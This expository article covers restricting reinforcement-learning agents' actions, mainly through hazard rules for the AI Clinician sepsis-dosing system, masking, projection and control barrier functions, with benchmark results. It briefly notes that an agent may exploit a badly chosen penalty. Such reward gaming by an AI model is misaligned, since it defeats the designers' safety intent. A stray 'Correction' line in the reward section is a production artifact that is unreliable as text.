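# Limiting the actions of a reinforcement-learning agent: fewer hazardous recommendations and the cost in performance

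## The agent's choices and what makes a recommendation hazardous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions that maximize a numerical score. Programmers have used it to play games, control robots and recommend medical treatment. Only the score guides the agent's learning, so it can settle on choices that a competent person would refuse to make if the score doesn't penalize them. To limit the agent's actions, its designers can forbid some of them, subtract points whenever the agent takes one, cap how often they occur, or confine the agent to actions that people took in the records it learned from. Any of these limits can reduce the number of hazardous choices, but they can also make the agent worse at its task, and it is often hard to determine by how much.

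Much of the medical work on this problem concerns the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Researchers at Imperial College London published it in 2018. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) retrained the system with penalties for hazardous doses and reported that it became safer without performing worse.

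Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. Habli, Lawton and Porter explain in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) that some patients develop septic shock, in which intravenous fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure and doctors add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. Doctors traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg, giving fluid until it stopped helping and only then starting a vasopressor. They now doubt that one target suits every patient, and they still disagree about the balance between fluid and vasopressors. This uncertainty is a reason to try a program that learns doses from what happened to earlier patients.

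### States, actions and rewards

The *state* is the description of the situation that the agent uses to make its choice. The AI Clinician's state comes from 48 recorded features, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. Its developers grouped similar descriptions into 750 clusters, and the agent treats patients in the same cluster alike.

The *action space* is the set of all actions the agent could choose from. Here each action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor for the next four hours, which gives 25 possible actions. The lowest level of each is "none". *medR* (2026), a paper on the design of rewards for clinical agents, still uses this grid, on a newer release of the same hospital database. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) also keeps the grid, along with the original time window, which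 runs from 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after and so allows at most 18 decisions per patient. A clinical action space can be much smaller. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), the agent decides each hour only whether to start vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor.

The *reward* is the number that the agent receives after an action. At the end of each patient's record, the AI Clinician receives +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues defend rewarding survival rather than blood pressure, because treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes worsened long-term survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues instead based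 the reward on both hospital mortality and hourly changes in blood pressure, lactate and other signs. The argument for survival seems good, given what patients care about most, but a reward based only on survival doesn't penalize the agent for a stroke that the patient survives.

(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Survival is a reasonable measure of what patients care about most, but it has a price: a stroke that the patient survives costs the agent nothing.")

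### Policies, values and learning from records

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Two functions keep track of that sum. For a policy π,

V(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, starting in state s and following π

Q(s, a) = the same expected sum, but with a as the first action and π afterwards

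Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards. The *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than what the policy normally does in that state. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q in every state. The *task value* of a policy is its expected total reward, excluding any safety penalty.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The AI Clinician uses 0.99, which has little effect over 18 four-hour steps, since a reward of 100 at the last step is worth about 84 at the first. Kalimouttou and colleagues also used 0.99, but with hourly steps over as many as 120 hours, and a reward at hour 120 is worth only about 30% as much at the start.

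This arrangement is a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Habli and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician therefore ignores a patient's previous states, and so could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

An untrained agent could not safely experiment on septic patients, so the AI Clinician learned from a fixed set of records, which is called offline reinforcement learning. For each combination of patient state and treatment, its developers counted how often patients moved to each other state, were discharged or died. They turned the counts into probabilities and computed the best policy for the resulting model. According to *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, the main difficulty with offline learning is that ordinary algorithms perform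 poorly because they extrapolate values for combinations of state and action missing from the records.

Records can be thin for some combinations of state and action. With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 combinations. The training set held 13,666 patients with about 14 decisions each, or some 197,000 decisions. That would be around ten per combination if clinicians had spread their choices evenly, but they did not, so some combinations have fewer.

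The records also omit things that a doctor at the bedside can see. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid loss that no electronic record captures. This omission could lead the system to suggest more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much already.

### Hazard rules

A *hazard rule* is a function h(s, a) that equals 1 if action a counts as hazardous in state s and 0 if it does not. An action with h(s, a) = 1 is a *flagged action*. One of the four conditions that Festor and colleagues wrote for sepsis flags the maximum vasopressor dose (above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute) in a patient whose mean arterial pressure exceeds 95 mmHg. Excessive pressure raises the risk of organ failure, bleeding and stroke.

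The function needs both inputs because a dose that may keep a patient with a pressure of 50 alive may be more than a patient with a pressure of 100 needs. The condition flags the five of the 25 actions that combine the top vasopressor level with any level of fluid, but only in states with high pressure. The threshold for "high" is partly a matter of convention. Festor and colleagues found no clear cut-off in the medical literature, so they repeated their comparison of the AI Clinician with human doctors over a range of thresholds.

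Engineers who have a reliable model of their system can apply a stricter test. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a safety function that equals 1 for actions verified as safe using the model and 0 for all others. This function may exclude harmless actions that nobody managed to verify, but it never admits a dangerous one, provided that the model covers how the real system behaves. A hazard rule, by contrast, allows any action that its writers did not list. Sepsis researchers have little choice but to use such rules, because no simulation of a septic patient is good enough to verify doses against. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions leave out other hazards, such as rapid infusions of fluid for patients with heart failure, so a dose that they do not flag may still be dangerous.

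The *hazard rate* of a policy is the share of its decisions in which it picks a flagged action. Because the rate is calculated over all decisions, a policy could choose the maximum vasopressor dose for every patient with high blood pressure and still have a low hazard rate if few patients have high blood pressure.

### Four reasons to exclude an action

An agent may be barred from taking an action because the action is hazardous, invalid, unsupported or merely suboptimal. Each of these judgements rests on different evidence.

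An action is *invalid* when the situation makes it impossible or useless. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give examples from games, such as walking into a wall or buying an item without enough gold. Dota 2 has a full action space of 1,837,080 actions, most of which are invalid at any given moment. In a clinical setting where the choice is whether or not to start vasopressin, "start" is invalid if the drug is already running, because it has no effect. Few actions in the sepsis grid are invalid, since a nurse could set up almost any of the 25 pairs of doses.

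Clinicians can give the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure, and sometimes do. The dose is hazardous because it is likely to cause harm. Establishing that requires knowing what the drug does to the body, not just how the infusion pump works or how often the dose has been prescribed.

An action is *unsupported* when clinicians took it too rarely in a given state for anyone to estimate its effects. If a hospital strictly followed the old protocol of giving fluids first, its records would contain almost no patients who received a low dose of vasopressor before any fluid. That treatment might be excellent, and practice has moved away from fluids and towards vasopressors, but no one could tell from the hospital's records. Statisticians call this a violation of positivity, the condition that every patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. *Reinforcement Learning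 in Neurocritical and Neurosurgical Care* lists it among the major limitations of clinical reinforcement learning.

Common practice can be hazardous too. Festor and colleagues also flagged giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid when mean arterial pressure was below 55, and they found that clinicians did this more than half the time when pressure was that low. A filter that removed only rare actions would not remove it.

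Finally, an action is *suboptimal* when another action has a higher Q in the same state. For example, a patient with slightly low blood pressure might have a 90% chance of survival on the second vasopressor level and 91% on the third. Choosing the second level is a small mistake, and no hospital would write a rule against it. The agent doesn't need such a rule either, because picking the highest Q already avoids the mistake if its estimates are right.

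These differences determine how much task value the best available policy can lose when an action is excluded. Removing an invalid action loses nothing, and neither does removing a suboptimal one, as long as the best action remains. A flagged action may be the best treatment for some patients, and removing it would leave them worse off. The loss from removing an unsupported action is unknown because the records needed to estimate it do not exist.

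### Outcomes, recommendations and doses

A bad action can have a good outcome. Most patients who receive too much vasopressor may survive, and some patients die despite the best available treatment. A hazard rule depends only on the state and the action, so it can classify a decision before the patient's outcome is known. But a lower hazard rate does not by itself show that fewer patients would die. Festor and colleagues counted flagged decisions and did not assess the patients' outcomes. They also think clinicians probably made some of those decisions knowingly. For example, a patient with bleeding around the brain and spasm in its arteries may need an abnormally high blood pressure, which a doctor may produce with vasopressors.

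Single cases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Jeter and colleagues, who criticised the AI Clinician in 2019, published the course of one patient whose clinicians had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours. Komorowski and colleagues replied that one selected patient proves little about a policy, and that circumstances outside the data probably explained the treatment. The reply is fair about average performance, but a doctor can judge a particular recommendation dangerous without knowing an average, and a hazard rule is a written form of that kind of judgement.

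There is also a gap between what a system recommends and what a patient receives. The AI Clinician is an assistive system, and a clinician makes the final decision. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, represent the gap with a mixture of two policies:

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base

The recommended policy is π_alg, the policy the clinician would follow without it is π_base, and the policy that actually reaches the patient is π_eff. The adherence level θ runs from 0 (the clinician never follows the advice) to 1 (the clinician always follows it). Even rare departures from the advice can provably produce results far worse than either π_alg or π_base would alone. This could happen, for example, if a recommended dose makes sense only as the first half of a plan and the clinician declines the second half.

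When researchers compare the AI Clinician's hazard rate with that of doctors, they compare recommendations that nobody carried out with doses that patients received. A clinician may also disagree with a recommendation without considering it dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked physicians in a simulated ward how much they agreed with a recommended dose, and then separately whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give it automatically.

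### An invented dosing example

A small example with made-up numbers lets us calculate the effect of each kind of limit. Every patient has high blood pressure. The agent decides once per patient whether to withhold a vasopressor or give the maximum dose, so discounting has no effect. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. For 90% of the patients, the drug makes almost no difference. The other 10% have a condition, such as a brain injury, that calls for high blood pressure. The hazard rule flags the maximum dose for every patient.

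If a patient survives with probability p, the expected reward is 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100.

| Patients | Share | Survival if withheld | Value | Survival at maximum dose | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special indication | 90% | 0.90 | 80 | 0.91 | 82 |
| Special indication | 10% | 0.70 | 40 | 0.90 | 80 |

The maximum dose has the higher value in both rows, so the best unrestricted policy gives it to everybody. This policy has a task value of 0.9 × 82 + 0.1 × 80 = 81.8 and a hazard rate of 100%.

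A dose that improves survival in both groups can still be hazardous, though this would be hard to argue if death were the only harm and the probabilities were certain. The reward leaves out strokes and bleeds that patients survive, and a doctor might well refuse to risk them for one extra survivor in a hundred. In practice, the probabilities would also be estimates. A randomised trial would need roughly 13,500 patients in each arm, about as many as in the AI Clinician's entire training set, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.90 and 0.91. An agent that always picks the highest Q acts on such a difference every time, however small or doubtful it is.

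The figure of 81.8 is the same whether or not the records show who has the special indication, because the best choice is the same for both groups. That changes once a limit removes the maximum dose. Survival then falls by one percentage point for patients without the indication and by twenty points for patients with it.

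## Forbidding actions outright: masking, replacement and projection

Suppose the designers of the invented dosing agent forbid every flagged action, so that it can only withhold the drug. Its hazard rate falls from 100% to zero, and its task value falls from 81.8 to

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76

The *cost of restriction* is the task value of the best unrestricted policy minus that of the best policy under the limit. Here it is 5.8 points. The limit lowers survival from 90.9% to 88%, about three more deaths per hundred patients. Patients with the special indication are a tenth of all patients but account for 4 of the 5.8 points. The other 1.8 points depend on the doubtful difference between 90% and 91% survival, so this part of the loss may not exist.

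This limit leaves one action per patient, so the agent has nothing more to learn. Most limits leave several, and the designers must then choose how to keep the agent to them. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into masking, replacement and projection. All of them make excluded actions impossible. If they enforce the same permitted set, they also have the same best policy, because an agent can always learn to propose the best permitted action. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the similar point that the best policy under any sufficiently permissive filter earns as much as any safe policy could. The loss in performance from restriction therefore depends on the permitted set, whichever method enforces it. The method does affect how easily an agent finds the best policy, and in experiments the differences have sometimes been large.

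### Three ways to enforce a permitted set

Let P(s) be the set of actions permitted in state s. It contains every action with h(s, a) = 0 under a hazard rule, but only actions verified as safe under the stricter test.

*Masking* removes the excluded actions before the agent chooses. If the agent's policy gives action a the probability π(a|s), the masked policy is

π_mask(a|s) = π(a|s) / Σ π(b|s) if a is in P(s), and 0 otherwise

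where the sum runs over all actions b in P(s). Dividing by the sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 and keeps their proportions.

*Replacement* lets the agent choose from the whole action space and then checks the choice. If the action isn't permitted, the system substitutes either an action drawn at random from P(s) or a fixed fail-safe action, such as braking in a car.

*Projection* also checks the choice afterwards, but it substitutes the permitted action nearest to the one that the agent proposed:

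executed action = the b in P(s) that minimizes dist(a, b)

This requires a measure of distance. Doses and motor forces have an obvious one, but a choice among unrelated drugs does not.

For a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 100 mmHg, the hazard rule flags the maximum vasopressor dose. The top row below shows made-up probabilities that an agent still in training might give the five vasopressor levels, with the fluid level fixed. The other rows show the chance that each dose is finally recommended.

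| | None | Second level | Third level | Fourth level | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Masking | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Random replacement | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Fail-safe replacement with "none" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |

Masking keeps the fourth level twice as likely as the third. Random replacement spreads the excluded half of the probability evenly over the permitted levels, so the agent tries more doses but acts less often on what it has learned. Projection moves that entire half to the fourth level. With continuous actions, projection moves the excluded probability to the exact boundary of the permitted set, so the agent tries boundary actions far more often than interior ones.

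Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting an action onto the boundary often left their system in a state with a smaller set of permitted actions, and that a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the set to almost nothing. Fail-safe replacement is harder in medicine than in driving, because a car can nearly always brake but no single dose, not even zero, is safe for everyone.

Some agents have no probabilities to mask. A Q-learning agent estimates Q for each action and picks the highest, so a mask restricts that choice to P(s). The mask should also apply while the agent is learning. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

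r + γ · max Q(s′, b), with the maximum taken over b in P(s′) only

Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions, including those the agent will never be allowed to use. Suppose one dose leads to a state where the best action is worth 80 but is masked, and the best permitted action is worth 40. Another dose leads to a state where the best action is permitted and worth 60. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, an agent that learned without the mask values the first dose at 80 and chooses it, but the mask then blocks the action worth 80 and the agent gets 40. An agent that learned with the mask values the first dose at only 40, so it chooses the other dose and gets 60.

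Masking, replacement and projection all carry the same risk when a designer adds them only after training. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent trained without a safeguard may come to rely on unsafe actions and never learn the safe alternatives.

### Control barrier functions

Projection needs a description of the permitted set that a computer can search quickly. Engineers often use a *control barrier function*, B(s), which is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a system that moves in steps, a simple form of the constraint is

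B(s′) ≥ (1 − α) · B(s), with α between 0 and 1

Each step may use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin, so a system that starts with a positive margin never reaches a negative one, as long as some available action always satisfies this constraint.

Suppose a robot is 10 metres from a wall and can move up to 5 metres towards it per step. If B is the distance to the wall and α is 0.2, the robot may move at most αB = 2 metres. If the agent proposes 1 metre, the filter leaves the action unchanged. If it proposes 3, 4 or 5 metres, projection reduces the move to 2. After a move of 2 metres, B is 8 metres and the next limit is 1.6 metres, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches the wall.

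For a system in continuous time, engineers write the rate of change of the state as m(s) + b(s)a, where m describes what the system does by itself and b describes the effect of the action. The constraint becomes

∇B(s) · (m(s) + b(s)a) ≥ −α(B(s))

∇B(s) is the gradient of B, and α is now an increasing function that equals zero when B does. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The action appears only linearly, so finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Engineers can add a bounded disturbance to the model to account for what they don't know about the system.

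The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Krasowski and colleagues note that a suitable B is hard to find, especially when obstacles move. They describe model predictive control as the other common way to write the constraint. The computer searches for a sequence of actions that stays safe and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely. It carries out the first action and repeats the search at the next step.

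Neither method is of much use for sepsis, because no such model of it exists. But the AI Clinician has 25 actions, so a program can enforce a hazard rule without a model by checking each action against the rule.

### Learning from altered actions

With replacement and projection, the action the agent proposes can differ from the one the system carries out. For example, the agent may propose the maximum dose and the filter may change it to the fourth level. A learning algorithm stores each experience as a state, an action, the next state and a reward, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to fill in that record when the two actions differ.

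In *naive* learning, the record pairs the maximum dose with the results of the fourth level. The agent has no reason to stop proposing the maximum, because proposing it works exactly as well as proposing the fourth level. This does no harm while the filter is in place, but if someone later removed it, the agent would still propose the maximum and patients would get it.

The *adaption penalty* method keeps the naive record but subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes the agent's action. The penalty can be constant or grow with the distance between the proposed and executed actions. The agent now earns slightly more reward by proposing the fourth level itself.

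The *safe action* method records the fourth level together with its results. The record is accurate, but the agent learns nothing about its original proposal. The method is also a poor fit for *on-policy* algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts a policy's probabilities in small steps. On-policy algorithms are designed for data in which the current policy chose the actions, but here the filter chose the fourth level. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from actions that something else selected, so the method suits them better.

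The *both* method stores two records for each altered action, one with the penalty and one with the safe action.

With a mask over discrete actions, the agent's choice and the executed action are always the same, so naive and safe-action learning coincide.

With continuous actions, naive learning also suffers from what *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls *action aliasing*. In the robot example, proposals of 3, 4 and 5 metres all produce a move of 2 metres, so an agent that proposes 4 cannot tell from the results whether to adjust upwards or downwards. Many algorithms for continuous actions use an actor to pick the action and a critic to estimate its value. If aliasing covers much of the action range early in training, the critic learns a value that doesn't depend on the action. The actor then cannot learn which actions are better, and training stalls, as *Koopman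 Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* explains.

The harm from aliasing depends partly on where the designer places the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns from the combined behaviour of the two, which compensates for some of the lost information. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm differentiates through the projection and loses the information directly. In both cases it helps to add a penalty that grows with distance from the permitted set, because a proposal of 5 metres then scores worse than a proposal of 3, and the agent can learn to move its proposals back towards the permitted set.

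### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested these choices on two simulated control tasks. In one, the agent applies a turning force to keep a pendulum upright, and two numbers describe the state. In the other, it holds a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a target position despite random disturbances. The drone moves only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state and two describe the action. For each task, the researchers computed a region that the system can always stay inside with the right actions. The permitted actions in each state were those certain to keep the system in this region for the next step.

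They ran PPO with both continuous and discrete actions, along with three off-policy algorithms: deep Q-networks (DQN) for discrete actions, and twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and soft actor-critic (SAC) for continuous ones. They ran each configuration ten times with different random seeds. Training lasted 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. None of the restricted agents ever broke the safety condition.

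On the pendulum task, almost all the trained agents, including the unrestricted ones, performed similarly, with average rewards between −0.06 and −0.15, where zero is best. The exceptions were the two PPO versions with projection and safe-action records, which earned −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones.

On the quadrotor, random replacement did best on average over the five algorithms when all methods used naive records. It also altered fewer actions than projection, and lower intervention rates usually went with higher rewards. The intervention rate for masking isn't comparable with the others because the researchers calculated it from the size of the permitted set.

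The results behind this average differ widely between algorithms. The table gives the mean rewards of trained quadrotor agents over 30 episodes and, in brackets, the share of actions that the filter altered.

| | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Random replacement, naive | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
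| Random replacement, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Fail-safe replacement, naive | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Fail-safe replacement, penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) | −0.20 (5%) |
| Projection, naive | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |

Of the restricted methods, masking performed worst with continuous PPO and best with TD3. Naive projection outperformed naive random replacement with continuous PPO but did clearly worse with discrete PPO. The standard deviations in the PPO columns are mostly around 0.1, so the smaller differences there mean little. With SAC, naive projection altered 52% of actions and scored −0.20, while naive random replacement altered 5% and scored −0.15.

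Training on safe-action records lowered PPO's performance as much as the theory predicts. With random replacement, discrete PPO scored −0.13 with naive records but −0.42 with safe-action records, and in the latter case the filter altered 82% of its actions. TD3, which can learn from actions it did not choose, scored −0.18 with safe-action records, slightly better than with naive ones.

The adaption penalty gave the highest training rewards and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection, averaged over the five algorithms. With it, the restricted agents also scored higher than the average of the unrestricted ones. Restricting actions cannot raise the best achievable performance, because any policy that is possible under a limit is also possible without it. If a restricted agent scores higher, the unrestricted agent must have failed to find the best policy available to it.

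Restricting the drone's actions seems to have helped only the agents that had failed to learn the task. Unrestricted continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had not learned to hold the drone in place. They scored between −0.86 and −0.90, with safety violation rates of 94% to 96%, so almost any method that kept the drone in the safe region would have beaten them. Unrestricted discrete PPO did learn the task. It scored −0.11 with no violations, and the best restricted version of the same algorithm got the same score.

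The penalty's effect also varies. It improved random replacement for continuous PPO from −0.39 to −0.28, made no difference for SAC, and slightly worsened the score for TD3. Krasowski and colleagues still recommend it where possible, but warn that on other tasks an agent might exploit a badly chosen penalty. These penalties were added to a hard restriction, so we can't infer from these results how a penalty would perform alone.

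### How far two small tasks carry

Krasowski and colleagues think their results will probably transfer to larger systems, since engineers often control a complex machine through a simple model with a disturbance term added. That argument is reasonable for the safety guarantee but weaker for the ranking of methods, which already changes from one algorithm to the next on a single task. Computing the permitted sets their way also takes too much computation as the number of state variables grows, and they call for tests on harder problems.

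Their version of masking for continuous actions was also at a disadvantage because it required the permitted set to be a box with the same centre as the full action space. Real permitted sets seldom have that shape, so the researchers had to fit a smaller box inside, and the agent lost some safe actions that the other methods left available.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, removed most of this handicap with three masks for convex sets, meaning sets without dents or holes. Their *ray mask* shrinks the whole action space into the permitted set along straight lines from the set's centre, c:

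executed action = c + (λ_P / λ_A) · (a − c)

Here λ_P and λ_A are the distances from c to the edge of the permitted set and to the edge of the full action space, in the direction of a. In the robot example, the full range is 0 to 5 metres and the permitted range is 0 to 2, so the centre is 1. Proposals of 3, 4 and 5 metres become 1.5, 1.75 and 2, so they remain distinct. However, the mask also changes proposals that were already safe, such as 1.5 metres, which becomes 1.125.

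With the *generator mask*, the agent chooses a point in a cube, and a linear formula turns that point into a permitted action. The *distributional mask*, which is the most similar to the discrete mask, cuts off the part of the policy's bell curve outside the permitted set and rescales the rest.

The researchers trained PPO with each mask on four tasks, using ten seeds. In the Seeker task, a point has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two tasks involve stabilizing a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot with six action dimensions learns to walk under a cap on its total motor power. The table gives the mean returns after training.

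| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted share of the action space | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| Standard PPO | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

Replacement roughly matched the masks on the two quadrotor tasks but did much worse on Seeker and Walker2D, so the earlier finding that replacement is the best method doesn't hold in general. It is also unclear when masking has the advantage. Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masks do better than replacement if the permitted share of actions isn't too small, yet the gap was widest on Walker2D, where that share was smallest.

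Walker2D also allows a rare estimate of how much restricting an agent's actions lowers its performance. The standard agent in the table learned nothing because the simulator ended the episode whenever the agent exceeded the power cap. Without the cap, standard PPO did slightly better than the ray mask and used excluded actions almost all the time. The cap therefore seems to have lowered the walking robot's returns only a little, but its returns varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 993 around the mean of 1,942) that this estimate is rough.

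These agents all learned by trial and error in a simulator, and Krasowski and colleagues leave offline learning to future research. A system as small as the AI Clinician would avoid most of the difficulties in this section. Its developers could delete the flagged entries from their table of states and actions, then recompute the best permitted policy for their model of the patients. They would have no altered actions to record and no actor whose training could be disrupted. The restrictions would still reduce performance, and any errors in the model would remain.

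### Truncated distributions and differentiable shields

Research since 2025 has mostly tried to help agents with continuous actions learn under a hard limit. One line of work returns to the distributional mask, which had two weaknesses. On Walker2D it took about 170 times as long to compute as standard PPO, and its learning rule used the wrong probabilities. The correct log-probability of an action is

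log π_mask(a|s) = log π(a|s) − log Z

where Z is the share of the original bell curve that lies inside the permitted set. The 2024 version treated Z as a constant during learning, although it changes whenever the policy does. The error can be large. If only 1% of the curve lies inside the set, every permitted action is 100 times as likely as the original curve implies.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, estimate Z by fitting boxes inside and around the permitted set, because Z can be calculated exactly and quickly for a box. To save time, they draw from the original curve up to 100 times and use the slower sampling method only if no draw is permitted. They trained PPO and SAC ten times each on Seeker in two and three dimensions and on the 2D quadrotor. On both Seeker tasks, agents with uncorrected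 probabilities struggled or failed to learn, while agents with corrected probabilities reached much higher returns. On the quadrotor, PPO earned the most when the permitted set was a box and the correction was exact. When the set had a more complicated shape, uncorrected PPO earned slightly more than PPO with approximate corrections.

The outer box often gave the highest returns even though its estimates of Z were the least accurate in three or more dimensions. According to the researchers, this is because very small values of Z make learning unstable, and the outer box overestimates Z. They compared truncated policies only with one another, so the experiment shows how to learn better under a given limit but not how much the limit reduces performance.

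Walter and colleagues used simulators that can directly calculate how a small change in an action would change the reward. With a filter, the algorithm must multiply the effect of the executed action on the reward by the effect of the proposed action on the executed one. For the robot near the wall, projection makes the second effect zero for every proposal above 2 metres, so the information from the simulator is lost. The ray mask keeps it above zero. The researchers adapted both methods to give the agent a better signal and tested them on three control tasks, where the safeguarded agents matched or exceeded the final performance of agents trained without a safeguard. As with the quadrotor, any advantage over unrestricted training has to come from easier learning.

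A filter can also work without a verified permitted set, at the price of its guarantee. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a group of neural networks to predict whether a four-legged robot would stay on its feet over the next fraction of a second. Their shield corrects the proposed action u₀ with a single formula:

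u = u₀ + g · max(0, c − g·u₀) / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ)

The vector g points in the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest, and the shield acts only if g·u₀ falls below the threshold c. σ measures how much the networks disagree, and λ sets how strongly the shield avoids falling short of the threshold. When σ is zero, the formula is an exact projection. The correction shrinks as disagreement grows, so the shield changes actions less when its predictions are less reliable. That may be sensible for a robot that a wrong correction could tip over, but it would be a worrying rule for drug doses. The researchers partly offset this effect by giving more weight to the most pessimistic networks.

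They also penalize the squared distance between the policy's usual action and the corrected one, much like an adaption penalty that grows with distance. In simulation, they compared the shielded robot with ordinary PPO and with PPO plus a learned barrier function with one-step lookahead. When they added random noise to the actions, ordinary PPO's returns fell almost to zero, while the shielded robot completed many more episodes and kept more of its return. It also did best when they pushed the robot, although all three methods got worse as the pushes became more frequent.

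The robot did best overall when the networks predicted 25 steps ahead, or half a second. Predictions 50 steps ahead were harder to learn and more pessimistic in unfamiliar conditions, so the shield intervened more often. Returns fell, and in some conditions the robot completed fewer episodes.

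## Deciding which actions are permitted

In the invented dosing example, forbidding the maximum dose to everyone lowers task value by 5.8 points. If the hazard rule exempted patients with the special indication, the reduction would be only 1.8 points, because the patients who need high blood pressure could still get that dose. But the exemption works only if somebody thinks of it and the records show who has the indication.

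Experts can write rules that define the set of permitted actions, or engineers can verify actions against a model of the system. A program can also learn from past outcomes which actions tend to end badly, or infer the limits from how experts behave.

### Rules written by experts

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the cooling plants of two large facilities. One was a university, and the other combined shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent set 12 values, such as target water temperatures and which machines to run, and it received more reward when the plant used less energy. Written rules placed 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates.

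The facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every constraint in advance. Some constraints conflicted, and at times no action satisfied them all. At other times the existing controller took actions that the agent's constraints ruled out. The researchers worked with Trane Technologies, which supplied the building management system, to relax the constraints that were too tight.

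Comparing a new rule with existing practice is an easy way to discover that the rule is too strict, but it assumes that existing practice is safe. In sepsis, clinicians often broke the rule against leaving low blood pressure untreated, so this comparison would have counted against that rule.

A program can check a constraint on an action immediately, but a constraint on a later temperature needs a forecast. The agent used a group of neural networks for this and kept an action only if

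μ + ασ ≤ u

μ is the networks' average prediction of the highest value that the measurement will reach, σ measures how much they disagree, α sets the level of caution and u is the limit. Unlike the shield on the four-legged robot, the cooling agent was therefore more likely to reject an action when the networks disagreed about it. It tested up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step, then usually chose the permitted action with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty.

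The agent and the existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar outside temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it met the constraints on measurements about as often as the existing controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes these results as evidence from two live field experiments, not from a broad, lasting rollout.

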